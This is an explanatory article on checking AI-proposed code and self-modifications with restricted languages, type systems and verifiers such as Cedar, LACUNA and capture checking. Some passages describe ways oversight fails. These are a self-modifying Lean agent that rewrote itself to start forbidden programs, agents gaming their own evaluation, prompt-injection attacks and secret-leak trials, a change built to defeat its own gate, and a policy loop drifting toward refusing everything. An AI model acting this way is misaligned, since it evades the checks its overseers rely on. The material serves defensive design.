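# Restricted languages and static verification as a gate on code changes proposed by AI

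## What does it mean to make an AI write its changes in a restricted, checked language?

A verification gate for AI-written code checks each change to a program before the change runs. An AI system drafts the change in a small programming language with strict rules. A separate program, the checker, analyses the text of the draft, and the change goes into use only if the checker can establish that it has certain properties. Otherwise the draft goes back to the AI system. Software engineers have long checked code from strangers before running it. Web browsers, for example, have done this with small downloaded programs since the Java applets of the 1990s. Sometimes an AI system drafts a change to the code, tools, prompts or policy that steer its own behaviour, which is called *self-modification*.

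The volume of AI-written code is one reason to want automatic checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's language model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase by May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's later stock-market filing puts Claude's share of "contributions" at more than 90% for September 2026, but Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the filing doesn't define a contribution and that nobody outside the company has verified its internal metrics. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude produces it. The company already has an automated Claude reviewer read each proposed change before merging. In a retrospective analysis, it found that such a review would have caught roughly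 a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is useful, but the review is an opinion about the code and can miss a fault without any sign that it has done so.

### The basic terms

Suppose an agent, an AI system that acts through software tools, sends jobs to a server. When a job fails, the agent waits and tries again. A rule in the agent's own code sets how long it waits.

A *domain-specific language* (DSL) is a programming language made for one kind of task. It leaves out much of what a general-purpose language such as Python can express. SQL, which is used to query databases, is a familiar example. A DSL for retry rules might offer whole numbers, arithmetic, comparisons and if-then-else, but no loops and no access to files or the network.

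A *type system* assigns each expression a kind of value and rejects programs that combine expressions of incompatible kinds. For example, it rejects `delay + "soon"` because `delay` is a number and `"soon"` is text.

*Static verification* shows that a program has a property for all inputs by analysing the program's text, without running it. A verifier can conclude from the text `if n > 59 then 59 else n` that the result is at most 59 for every `n`. The property to verify comes from the *specification*, the formal statement of what the program must or must not do. A specification for the retry rule could be that every job's delay is at least 0 and at most 59 seconds.

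A checker has *soundness* if whatever it accepts does satisfy the property. A sound checker for the retry rule never lets through a draft that could return a delay of −8 seconds. It may well refuse a harmless draft because it cannot find the argument for it, which is a *false rejection*. (A checker that refuses everything is perfectly sound.)

The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold: the checker, the specification, the compiler, the hardware and the assumptions about the environment. If the compiler translates division wrongly, the deployed rule can return −8 even though the verifier checked the source code correctly.

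### From draft to deployment

Suppose the agent currently waits ten seconds after every failure, so that jobs which fail together also come back together. The AI wants to spread them over a minute. Its draft starts from a number `h` computed from the job's name. This number is a 32-bit integer, which means that it lies between −2,147,483,648 and 2,147,483,647. The draft drops the minus sign if there is one, divides by 60 and keeps the remainder:

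`delay = abs(h) rem 60`

The parser first checks the draft against the language's grammar. It would reject a draft that began by importing a networking library, because the grammar has no import instruction. The actual draft passes, and the type checker then confirms that every operation receives the kind of value it needs and that the rule as a whole returns a number.

Next the verifier combines the draft with the specification into one question, whether any `h` makes the delay less than 0 or more than 59. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers and similar data can be satisfied, can answer questions of this form. Here it finds that `h` = −2,147,483,648 does. The 32-bit range has one more negative number than positive numbers, so this number has no positive counterpart. In the wrap-around arithmetic that most processors use, taking its absolute value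 returns the same negative number, and the remainder on division by 60 is −8.

The gate returns the draft to the AI with the offending input attached. The AI tries again and swaps the two operations:

`delay = abs(h rem 60)`

The code now takes the remainder first, which gives a number between −59 and 59 for every `h`. The absolute value is then between 0 and 59, and the verifier accepts the code.

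The accepted draft is still tested, because the specification covers only part of what people want from the rule. The rule `delay = 0` also satisfies the specification, but it would send every failed job back at the same instant. A trial run on last week's job names checks whether the accepted draft spreads real jobs evenly. If the tests go well, the gate releases the change for deployment. The released text must match the text that the verifier analysed, character for character.

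Existing systems arrange these steps differently. In proof-carrying code, the author supplies the proof along with the program. In eBPF, the Linux kernel checks small programs before loading them. SEVerA extends verification to agent programs that call a neural network.

### Why tests alone would have missed the fault

The first draft was wrong for one input out of 4,294,967,296. One million random tests would have missed the error with a probability of about 99.98%. Trying every input is feasible for a rule with a single 32-bit number. With two, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations, and a machine that tried a billion per second would need about 585 years. The argument for the corrected draft has two short steps and covers all inputs at once, because it depends on the range of the remainder rather than on particular values of `h`.

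The advantage of a sound checker over tests grows when an AI system can submit hundreds of drafts. Each attempt is another chance for a faulty draft to pass the tests, and a system that learns from its failures may learn only to satisfy the tests. A sound checker accepts only drafts that have the property it checks, no matter how many are submitted. But the checker must actually be sound, because hundreds of attempts also make it more likely that a draft will exploit a flaw in it.

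### What counts as the system's own code

The retry rule is a small part of what an AI system might change about itself. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into a language model and a *harness*, the code around the model that builds prompts, processes answers, calls tools and keeps track of state. Self-modification can change the harness's main program, the tools, the prompts, and the policy rules that define what the agent may do. It can also change the operating system on which everything runs.

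Some of these layers are easier to check than others. A policy rule about which files the agent may delete, or how much money it may spend, can be written in a small language with little loss of meaning. A prompt is ordinary prose, and although a checker can confirm that a prompt template has a value for each blank, it cannot show that the model will follow the completed instruction.

Unlike code, model weights are numbers that training adjusts inside the neural network, so they contain no expressions for a type checker to reject. A gate built for code can check little more than the format and size of a weights file. The training script is code, so a gate could check, for instance, which data it reads, but approving the script gives no assurance about how the resulting model will behave.

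### How current self-modifying agents accept a change

The best-known agents that rewrite themselves do so without a gate of this kind. Their history begins with a stricter idea, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider such proofs impossible in practice and replace them with experiments. Their example is a new testing tool for a coding agent. Whether the tool helps depends on the task and on how the underlying model was trained, and a tool tuned for one setup may confuse an agent in another.

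That is a good argument against proofs of benefit, but a much weaker one against proofs of narrow properties. For example, whether a delay can be negative does not depend on the model's training. A developer could use a benchmark to test whether a change is beneficial and still require a proof that a new tool writes only to one folder.

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts each round by choosing a parent from an archive of earlier agents. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes one new feature and writes it into its own Python code. The child attempts 10 programming tasks and, if it can still edit code, 50 more. Every child that compiles and can still edit a codebase enters the archive, even if it doesn't beat its parent. A higher score only improves its chance of becoming a parent, and the best agent's lineage includes two dips in performance.

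Zhang and colleagues kept the language model frozen. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of their sample of SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the initial agent. SWE-bench is a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects. The agents ran in isolated environments under time limits, and the researchers saw no sign of harmful behaviour. They warn that changes optimised only for a benchmark may introduce vulnerabilities, which would not show up in the score.

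In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed, handwritten procedure turned benchmark logs into instructions for the next change. Its successor, *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), makes the component that proposes changes editable too. That component's opening instruction is simply to modify any part of the codebase. The agent can rewrite its prompts, tools, memory, error handling and control flow. It cannot change the underlying model, the task data or the evaluator, or, in the main experiments, the procedure that selects parents. These limits are partly meant to keep the agent from gaming its own evaluation.

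Some of the results are strong. On a test of predicting which papers a conference had accepted, the score rose from 0.0 to 0.710, although Zhang and colleagues note that the initial agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. A child only has to compile to enter the archive. Isolation limits what a bad variant does once it runs, and logging records it, but no step in the loop establishes beforehand what the variant can do.

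Both projects use Python for the same stated reason, that it can express any computation and so does not restrict the search. The designer of a gate, however, wants to restrict the search. Some agents are even harder to check because they change while they are running. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Gödel Agent, which patches its own program during execution, and Live-SWE-Agent, which revises its tools during a task. A gate for such agents would have to check each edit while the agent is running.

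### Checking the answers or checking the change

In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply a formal checker to an agent's answers, not to the changes it makes to itself. The agent's task is to prove theorems in Lean, a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that comes with a program for checking whether a proof is valid. Between generations, the agent rewrites its own workflow, prompts and tools, while a fixed runtime around it does the scoring.

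A rewritten agent first has to pass basic execution and smoke tests, which confirm that it runs and returns results in the expected form. No one proves anything about the new code. Li and colleagues use Lean afterwards, to check the proofs that the agent submits. The runtime does not rely on the agent's own report of success and rechecks each proof against the original theorem. It rejects proofs that contain Lean's placeholders for missing steps, and it blocks commands that would let the agent swap in an easier theorem. On 244 problems not used for selection, the solve rate rose from 12.7% for the initial agent to 45.1% after 15 generations. The size of the gain is uncertain because this was a single run, but the proofs are valid as long as Lean and the runtime are sound.

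A mathematician who wants only a proof may need to check only the proof, since its validity doesn't depend on the program that found it. There is also time to check it, because a proof does no harm until someone uses it. Many agents instead take actions, such as deleting a file or making a payment, and a check that runs after the action is too late to prevent it.

Checking an agent's answers also doesn't restrict what it does while producing them. One agent in the Lean experiment rewrote itself to search for lemmas by starting other programs, which the fixed runtime forbids. The runtime's guard blocked this when the agent ran, and a descendant that dropped that code scored poorly. If the agent had been limited to a language with no operation for starting programs, the parser would have rejected the draft before any of it ran.

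## Why does a smaller language make checking possible?

A parser can stop a draft from starting other programs only if the language has no way to start them that the parser would miss. Python has many such ways. For example, a Python program can build a command as text while it runs and then execute it, so searching the draft for forbidden words isn't enough. The checker would have to work out what the program does, and no checker can do that for every program in a general-purpose language.

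### Rice's theorem

In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is *undecidable*, which means that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the property. A semantic property concerns what a program does, such as whether it ever deletes a file. Whether the program's text contains the word `delete` is not a semantic property, and a text search can check it. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

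The proof starts from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program finishes on a given input or runs forever. Alan Turing had already shown that no procedure can answer this in every case. If one could, a programmer could write a program that uses the procedure to predict its own behavior and then does the opposite. The program would loop forever if the procedure predicted that it would finish, and stop if the procedure predicted that it would loop, so the procedure would be wrong either way.

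Now suppose that someone had a perfect checker for the property "never deletes a file". Take any program P that only computes, and any input x, and write a new program Q with two steps:

1. Run P on x.
2. Delete a file.

Q deletes a file exactly when P finishes on x, so a perfect checker could determine whether P halts on x by checking Q. Turing showed that no procedure can do this for every P and x, so the perfect checker cannot exist. The same argument works for any other non-trivial property if step 2 is changed. If a program that runs forever has the property, the new step 2 behaves like some program that lacks it. If a program that runs forever lacks the property, the new step 2 behaves like some program that has it.

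The theorem rules out a checker that is always right, always answers and covers every program in a general-purpose language. It doesn't show that any particular program is impossible to verify. It also assumes a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so a checker could in principle go through all of them, but a single kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states.

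### A change that consults its own gate

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) apply this argument to a gate that must decide whether a change makes an agent better. They construct a change that runs the gate on the change's own text. The new agent fails at its task if the gate accepts the change and succeeds if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way. They acknowledge that this is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, but their proof also shows how to build the change that defeats a given gate. They reach the same result for a gate that only has to find one improvement among many proposals.

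Hiding the gate's code from the AI makes it harder to find a change that defeats the gate, but such a change still exists. Adding randomness doesn't make a guarantee possible either. If a random gate erred at most a third of the time on every input, an ordinary program could calculate the gate's acceptance probabilities and use them to judge every input correctly, which is impossible.

These are worst-case results. They don't show that any real agent has written such a change, and they don't apply to a gate that consults a human.

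### Ways around the theorem

A checker can get around this limit by rejecting some safe programs. For example, it might reject every program that contains an instruction to delete a file, even when the instruction is in a branch that never runs. Such a checker can be sound and always produce a result. Its usefulness depends on how many good programs it rejects.

The gate can also require the author to supply a proof and check only that the proof is valid. Moser and colleagues point out that such a gate always finishes and never accepts a bad change, but misses infinitely many real improvements. To prove that a new agent is better, the author must also prove that the old one does worse. If the old one fails because it runs forever, there may be no proof that it runs forever.

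A designer can instead shrink the language. The checker then covers fewer programs but may be able to judge all of them correctly. The proof of Rice's theorem no longer works if programs cannot contain unbounded loops, because step 1 of Q has to run an arbitrary program P.

Moser and colleagues also consider limiting the evaluation to a fixed number of candidates, each with a fixed running time. This stops the self-consulting change, which would run out of time because it has to run the whole gate inside itself. But the gate then checks only the timed score. Suppose an agent can solve ten tasks, all too slowly to count, and each update makes it fast at one task but breaks another. The gate approves each update because the timed score rises. After five updates, that score has risen from 0 to 5, but the number of tasks the agent can solve at any speed has fallen from 10 to 5.

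### What designers leave out

Designers usually remove unbounded loops and recursion first. If a program can only loop over finite lists, it always finishes, but some questions about it can still be undecidable. A program without any loop can calculate a polynomial in several whole numbers, and Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof in 1970 that no procedure can tell, for every polynomial, whether some input makes it zero. So designers often restrict arithmetic too, for example by limiting the size of numbers or forbidding multiplication of two unknowns.

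Pointers are memory addresses that a program can handle as values. If a program can calculate these addresses freely, an assignment that appears to update a counter may overwrite any other data. Without pointers, the checker can determine which variable each assignment changes, and the program cannot write outside its own data, which is the core of *memory safety*.

Reflection lets a program look up functions by name, or turn text into code, while it runs. Without it, every call names its target in the program's text, so the checker can list everything the program might call.

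In Python, any line can open a file or a network connection. Such access is called *ambient* because code has it without being passed it. A language without ambient input and output can limit programs to calculating a result. If a program needs to do more, such as write a file, its caller can pass it a capability, an unforgeable value that the code must have to perform that action. The checker can then determine from the program's inputs what it is able to do.

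A language for describing changes can also omit any way to refer to the parts that must stay fixed, such as the checker or the logs. A change written in that language cannot alter those parts, provided that no remaining instruction allows access to them indirectly. For example, an instruction that can write to any file could change the checker, because the checker is also stored in a file.

### Cedar

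Cedar is an open-source language from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for rules about who may do what. An application sends a request that names a user, an action and a resource, and Cedar answers with "allow" or "deny". Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, their paper for the OOPSLA programming-languages conference, use a to-do-list application as their example. This rule lets users do anything with the lists they own:

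`permit(principal, action, resource) when { resource is List && resource.owner == principal };`

Cedar denies every request that no `permit` rule covers, and a `forbid` rule overrides any `permit` rule. Rules can compare values, test whether a user belongs to a group and match text against simple patterns. They have no general loops, no changeable state, no input or output and no side effects. As a result, every decision terminates and doesn't depend on the order of the rules.

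Cedar's validator is a type checker that compares each rule with a schema, which lists the application's kinds of users and resources and their attributes. It rejects a rule that refers to the owner of something that has no owner. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that Cedar ignores any rule that produces an error while it runs. Without the validator, a `forbid` rule with a misspelt attribute could therefore have no effect.

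To check whether two sets of rules allow the same requests, which the validator cannot do, Cedar's *symbolic compiler* translates them into a formula for an SMT solver. It replaces the particular user and resource with unknowns, and the application's data with unknown functions, such as one that gives the owner of each list. In the formula, the rule above becomes the condition that the owner of the unknown list is the unknown user. One formula can therefore represent every possible request and every set of data that fits the schema. The solver then looks for a request that one set of rules allows and the other denies. If it finds one, the developer gets that request as a counterexample. If there is none, the two sets are equivalent.

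Groups complicated this translation. A Cedar group can belong to another group, but membership can never be circular. Without this condition, a solver might return a counterexample in which teams A and B belong to each other. Stating the condition for all teams would make the problem undecidable, and the solver might time out. But a Cedar rule can access only a finite set of users, groups and resources, which the compiler can determine from the rule's text. Cutler and colleagues therefore need to state the condition only for that set, which in this example contains teams A and B. If a rule could search through groups in an unbounded loop, the compiler could not determine such a set from its text.

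The resulting analysis is sound, complete and decidable. If it reports that two sets of rules are equivalent, they are, and if it reports a counterexample, the counterexample is real. Rice's theorem rules out such an analysis for a general-purpose language, but Cedar's analysis only has to cover Cedar rules.

### What the analysis costs and what it rests on

Cutler and colleagues measured how long it takes to check a rewritten set of rules. In a GitHub-like application, a developer might merge a rule for writing to a repository and a rule for sorting its bug reports into one rule that lists both actions. The merged rule is equivalent to the originals until someone adds a new action to the schema as a subtype of writing, which the merged rule covers and the original rules do not. A reviewer could easily miss this difference. For this application, the analysis took about 61 milliseconds (the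 median of 50 runs) on the correct version and 71 on the faulty one. Across three example applications, the medians ranged from 45 to 134 milliseconds. The analysis is fast enough to run on every draft, although the examples were small.

The guarantee also took human work. AWS took about six months to build a formal model of Cedar in Lean and prove its main properties, according to *Lean Into Verified Software Development*. The proofs establish, among other things, that `forbid` always overrides `permit`, that Cedar allows nothing without a matching `permit` rule, and that the validator is sound. Cutler and colleagues found several bugs while writing the proofs. As of 2024, they had proved the translation into SMT formulas correct only on paper, and a proof in Lean was under way.

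The engine that answers requests is a separate program, written in Rust. AWS checks it against the Lean model by giving both the same random inputs and comparing the results. This testing had uncovered nearly two dozen bugs by 2024, but it can miss differences. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) proposes replacing the hand-written engine with C code that a machine generates and checks. This links the rules to the running code more strongly, but only for a narrower language than Cedar.

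AWS has since released the analysis as an open-source toolkit, described in AWS News' *Introducing Cedar Analysis* (2025), which includes the symbolic compiler and a command-line tool for comparing sets of rules. The compiler can also decide *inclusion*, which means whether every request that one set of rules allows is also allowed by another. *AutoCedar* (2026) uses such comparisons to guide an AI that writes Cedar policies.

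### A language for policy changes only

Inclusion is the right test for a gate that lets an AI make its own rules stricter but not looser. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes such a gate in Antahkarana, a software system for running agents. When an agent proposes an action, a learned scorer rates how risky or unusual it is. A component called the control ring uses the score and the type of action to choose one of four verdicts: allow, notify, soft-block or hard-block. If the verdict is "allow", the ring issues a single-use token for that action, and the parts of the system that act on the outside world accept nothing without one.

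The AI can propose changes to the policy in a format that can express only policy rules, such as a threshold or a blocked category. The format cannot express changes to the evaluation pipeline or the verifier, so the AI cannot propose them. Each proposal goes through a fixed series of tests. A proposal that tightens the policy can take effect automatically if it passes, but one that loosens the policy always needs a human's approval. The software determines whether a proposal tightens or loosens the policy, regardless of what the AI claims.

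A new policy *tightens* an old one if every request that the new policy allows was already allowed under the old one. To check this, a solver can look for a request `r` that breaks the rule:

`new(r) and not old(r)`

If no such request exists, the change is a tightening. (Soni's software places policies in a fixed order from loose to strict instead of calling a solver.)

In Soni's demonstration, the AI had seen several near misses and lowered the threshold for notifications from 0.80 to 0.59. Let `s` be a request's risk score, and count a request as allowed if it stays below the threshold and so passes without a notification. The query becomes:

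`s < 0.59 and not (s < 0.80)`

No number is both below 0.59 and at least 0.80, so there is no solution and the change is a tightening. For the reverse change, from 0.59 to 0.80, the solver could return a score of 0.70, and a human would have to decide.

When a proposal changes only one number, it is obvious without a solver whether the change tightens or loosens the policy. But suppose a proposal lowers the threshold to 0.59 and also lifts a ban on payments. The AI might describe this as a tightening because the threshold went down. The solver would find a payment with a score of 0.30 that the old policy blocked and the new one allows.

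The query assumes that a request gets the same score before and after the change. If someone retrains the scorer, an action that used to score 0.85 might score 0.40 and pass even the stricter threshold.

Soni checked separately that actions cannot get around the control ring, using a simplified model of how the ring, the tokens and a supervisor work together. A program went through all 291 reachable states of the model and found none in which an action goes ahead without a valid token, an agent keeps acting after the supervisor has stopped it, or a token works twice.

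This result is exhaustive only for a small model that leaves out the learned scorer, and it does not cover the running code. The three properties do not include the tightening rule. To keep the model consistent with the code, Soni replays execution records through the model, and one million synthetic records passed. Soni also tests the checker on deliberately broken models. All the results come from Soni's own test suite, which Soni acknowledges as a basic limitation.

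### Can automatic tightening end in refusing everything?

Soni writes that an unattended system of this kind "can only converge toward caution". Without a human, the set of allowed requests can shrink but never grow. The tightening rule by itself would let the system converge to a policy that refuses every request, because such a policy is a tightening of any other. If the threshold drops to zero, the query still has no solution.

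Antahkarana also requires a proposed policy to do better than the existing one on a collection of past cases, which makes overly strict policies less likely. A policy that refused everything would fail because it would cause many false alarms. In an earlier test on three such collections, adjusted thresholds cut the share of missed problems from 50–67% to zero without causing any false alarms. But the comparison protects only the kinds of request in the collection, so the policy could still refuse a rare but legitimate one. An attacker who could stage near misses might also push the system to block more and more.

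A stricter policy is not always safer, because the added rule might stop the agent from warning its operator or reversing a mistaken payment.

A gate can guard against this with a second query. Its designers write a policy, `floor`, that allows the requests which must always remain possible. The solver then looks for one that the new policy refuses:

`floor(r) and not new(r)`

A floor is a policy that defines the access that must remain allowed, and the AI must have no way to change it. The gate searches for a request that the floor allows but the new policy denies. If it finds one, it rejects the change, even though the change tightens the policy. Cedar's tools can run this search because, as *AutoCedar* points out, many requirements can themselves be written as Cedar policies. Checking only that the new policy allows at least something would be much weaker, since a policy that allows one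 useless request would pass.

### What a small language cannot express

A small language is only moderately limiting for access control. Cutler and colleagues rewrote two sets of permissions from OpenFGA, another authorization system, one resembling Google Drive's and the other GitHub's. They had to simplify only the kinds of owner that a repository can have. They could also translate a sample of AWS's existing access policies fairly directly by hand.

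Cedar cannot express some ordinary rules by itself. In the 2024 version, a rule could multiply a number only by a constant, so it could not multiply a price by a quantity. A Cedar rule also cannot limit an agent to five deletions an hour by itself, because it has no record of earlier requests. The application can count deletions and send the total with each request, but the limit then depends on a counter that Cedar's analysis doesn't cover. Rego, a competing policy language, has recursive rules and lets users define their own ways of combining evidence. However, it builds on a language called Datalog, and no algorithm can always determine whether two Datalog programs are equivalent.

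A self-improving agent loses far more from this restriction. The Darwin Gödel Machine raised its benchmark score by adding features to its own Python code that a format for thresholds and blocked categories cannot express. An agent limited to that format cannot write a new tool, repair its scorer or find a better way to plan. Soni's later releases therefore let the AI propose changes to its abilities as well. In one run, a small model's accuracy on held-out tasks rose from 20% to 70% after the system adopted a strategy it had proposed. The gate accepted the strategy because of its measured accuracy and security test results. A query about policy rules could not have shown that the strategy works better.

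Designers can make a small language more useful by adding operations, as Cedar's developers did for IP addresses and decimal numbers. Each new operation needs an implementation in general-purpose code, which becomes part of the trusted base. The operation also needs a translation into the solver's logic, because otherwise the analysis cannot cover any rule that uses it.

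## What can a type checker stop before the code runs?

An agent that writes new tools for itself needs loops, functions and data structures, and Cedar has no way to define them. Scala, a general-purpose language, has all three. Its compiler can check a program's types, though it cannot always determine what the program will do.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, put this compiler between a language model and a running program. Where the program needs something from the model, the developer writes a call of the form `agent[T](task)`. The task is an instruction in plain English, and `T` is the type of value that the program expects back. Such a call is a *typed hole*, a gap in the program with a known type but no code in it yet. For example, a developer might want to know which jobs on a server keep failing:

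`val stuck: List[String] = agent("names of jobs that failed three times")`

When the program reaches this line, LACUNA sends the model the instruction, the expected type, the surrounding source code and a list of the available variables. The model returns Scala code, which LACUNA inserts into the gap and compiles there. If the code compiles, it runs, and its result becomes the value of `stuck`. If it doesn't, the model receives the compiler's error messages and tries again, up to a limit set by the developer. After the last failed attempt, the call raises an exception, which the surrounding program can handle.

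A compiler for a typed language normally runs once, before the program starts, and information about local variables is lost by the time the program runs. Zhao and colleagues added a step to the Scala compiler that saves this information at each `agent` call so a second compilation can use it later. The model's code must therefore pass the same checks as code a developer typed in the same place.

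### Names, types and missing cases

In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the program defines `tax` but not `price`. The model, asked to apply the tax to the price, writes `price * (1.0 + tax)`. The compiler rejects this code because `price` is undefined. Python would raise an error only when it reached that line, after running the earlier ones.

The compiler also rejects text where the program needs a number, and it rejects `null`, the value that stands for "nothing", where the program needs a name. If the developer has listed every possible value of a type, the compiler can find values that the code doesn't handle. For a type with the values red, green and blue, it rejects code that handles only red and green.

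Another example shows why the check has to come first. A variable called `balance` holds 100, and the model's task is to subtract 50 and return the new balance as a whole number. The model writes two lines:

`balance -= 50`

`s"remaining: $balance"`

The first line is correct, but the second produces text instead of a number. The compiler rejects both lines together, so the subtraction never happens and the balance is still 100. If the program had run the lines one by one and checked the result only at the end, the balance would already be 50. A second attempt would subtract another 50 and leave the account empty.

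This all-or-nothing guarantee applies only to code that the compiler rejects. Code that compiles can still fail halfway, for example because a server doesn't respond, and the effects of its earlier steps remain. It can also contain further `agent` calls, which the model fills in only when execution reaches them. If the model never produces valid code for an inner call, the outer code has already run up to that call.

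Zhao and colleagues wrote roughly 400 test cases, each combining surrounding code with a valid or invalid snippet. The compiler handled all of them as intended. The tests don't involve a model, so they cover only the kinds of mistakes the researchers thought of.

### Variables as permissions

The checks so far don't limit what code does while computing its result. In ordinary Scala, code of type `Int` can delete a folder and then return the number 5. Haskell's types also record whether code affects the outside world. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) gives the example of a public calculator that runs on a language model. A malicious user might tell it to delete all files on the server and then compute a factorial. The compiler rejects code that does this, because the code's type is marked `IO`, for input and output, and the program expects a plain `Int`.

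Scala can do something similar with *capture checking*, an experimental compiler feature. Programs access files and the network through capabilities, and a function's type lists the capabilities it uses. For example, a function that takes a file name and uses the capability `io` to return the file's contents has the type `String ->{io} String`. A function of type `String -> String` uses no capabilities. Capture checking adds little to compile time. *What's in the Box* (2025) reports that it took less than 15% of the time needed to compile Scala's standard library.

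The capabilities available at an `agent` call therefore determine what the model's code may do. If the only capability is to read a file, the code can read the file but cannot send its contents over the network. The code also cannot keep a capability for later use. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the capability `io` exists only within one block of the program. The model's code may use `io` there to read a file and return the text, but the compiler rejects the code if it returns a function that could read files later.

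Capture checking's guarantee covers manipulated models as well as honest models that make mistakes. A model may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page (*prompt injection*) and write correct code that serves the attacker's purpose. Capture checking doesn't prevent the manipulation, but it limits the resulting code to the capabilities that the developer provided. If the task requires sending email, the attacker may still be able to make the agent send the wrong email.

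The guarantee also depends on closing other routes to the outside world. Scala code can, for instance, use reflection or force a value into a different type without a check. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compile the model's code in *safe mode*, which forbids such features. Some checks must still wait until the code runs. The compiler can confirm that code has a capability for a certain folder, but a path built at run time might lead out of that folder, so the paper's library checks each path when the code uses it.

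The same principle can cover tools that an agent writes for itself. In *L3M* (2026), an agent writes a new tool as a Lean program, and the tool becomes available the next time the agent starts. The tool can use only the capabilities the agent already had, so it needs no new permission, though it may still be useless or wrong.

### Working with secrets the model cannot see

Agents often have to process data they must not reveal. Odersky and colleagues wrap such data in a type called `Classified`. The agent's code cannot take the content out and can only pass in a function, which the wrapper applies to the content before wrapping the result. The function must be *pure*, meaning it uses no capabilities, so it cannot save the content to an ordinary file or send it anywhere. If the agent prints a wrapped value, it sees only asterisks, while the user sees the content on a separate channel.

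A cloud model can therefore write a program that summarises a confidential contract without seeing the contract. The program passes the text to a second, local model that the user trusts. In LACUNA, the local model can also write new code after reading the text, and the compiler applies the same restriction to this code.

Odersky and colleagues tested the wrapper with two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5, in 131 trials each. In 120 of them, an ordinary task came with a prompt injection. In the other 11, the user asked for secrets directly or pretended to be someone with the right to see them. Without the wrapper, Claude revealed secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax in 11. With it, neither model revealed any.

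The trials alone are weak evidence for a guarantee, because a system that leaked 2% of the time would still have about a 7% chance of completing 131 trials without a leak. The type rules are a better argument because they apply to every program the compiler accepts. *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that an extended form of capture checking is sound. The proof is about a formal model of the language, so a bug in the compiler could still let a secret through. The rules also don't cover timing, so if a function takes longer when a password begins with a certain letter, an observer could learn the letter from the delay.

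Types can also control where data comes from. Zhou and colleagues describe an agent that compiles bibliographies and may write only entries from DBLP, a database of computer-science papers. The function that writes to the file accepts only values of type `Trusted`, which the agent can obtain only by fetching records from DBLP. The agent can sort and filter these records but cannot invent one, although it can still choose an irrelevant paper.

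### What the benchmark results show

Zhao and colleagues first tested LACUNA on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 difficult questions that an agent answers by searching a fixed collection of documents. With the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, LACUNA answered 27.1% correctly. The compiler rejected 8.6% of the model's snippets, and the model needed 0.7 retries per question on average. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the compiler's check doesn't reduce accuracy, but they didn't compare LACUNA with an agent whose code isn't checked.

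Zhao and colleagues also tested LACUNA on τ²-bench, in which an agent helps simulated customers of shops, airlines and telephone companies. LACUNA solved 76.0% of 392 tasks with the same model. According to their table, the benchmark's standard agent, which calls tools directly instead of writing code, solved 90.0%, though they call LACUNA "on par" with it. The gap was largest on the retail tasks, where LACUNA solved 58.8% and the standard agent 80.9%. The compiler rejected 22.4% of LACUNA's snippets on these tasks. With a weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it rejected 89% on one set of telephone-company tasks, and most turns there made no progress.

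Typed code doesn't always perform worse. On the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench, Odersky and colleagues' typed agents scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher than agents that called tools directly. The two results are hard to compare because Odersky and colleagues used different models and their system leaves the agent's main loop outside the model's code.

The rejection rates are a poor measure of safety, because a misspelt variable counts the same as an attempt to open a forbidden file and neither benchmark contains attacks. Zhao and colleagues therefore also ran LACUNA on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. The attacks succeeded in 7 of 949 trials with Gemini 2.5 Pro and in 1 of 949 with o4-mini. Zhao and colleagues link the successful attacks to capabilities that the tasks legitimately needed. Their results don't include an unprotected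 agent, so it is unclear how many of the other attacks the type system stopped and how many the models would have ignored anyway.

### Checking types while the model writes

LACUNA checks a snippet after the model has finished it. The system in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) applies the type rules while the model is still writing. A language model writes code one *token* (usually a short piece of text) at a time. Before adding a token, the system checks whether the code with that token could still become a well-typed program. If it couldn't, the system rules out the token and picks another from the model's remaining options. An ordinary compiler cannot do this because it checks only complete programs.

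In one test, a model had written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number. `parseInt` converts text to a whole number, so it needs text as input. The model was about to move on to the next input without fixing the error. The software searched for ways to turn a number into text and found `.toString()`, which the model then used.

Mündler and colleagues tested six models on two collections of short programming tasks in TypeScript. When the models wrote programs from scratch, the method reduced the number that failed to compile by 75% on one collection and 56% on the other. Enforcing only the grammar would have reduced failures by at most 9% and 5%. But the share of correct programs rose by only 3.5% in relative terms. For one model, Gemma 2 27B, 9 of the 26 programs that compiled only because of the method were still wrong. The method increased the typical writing time by 39% and 52%.

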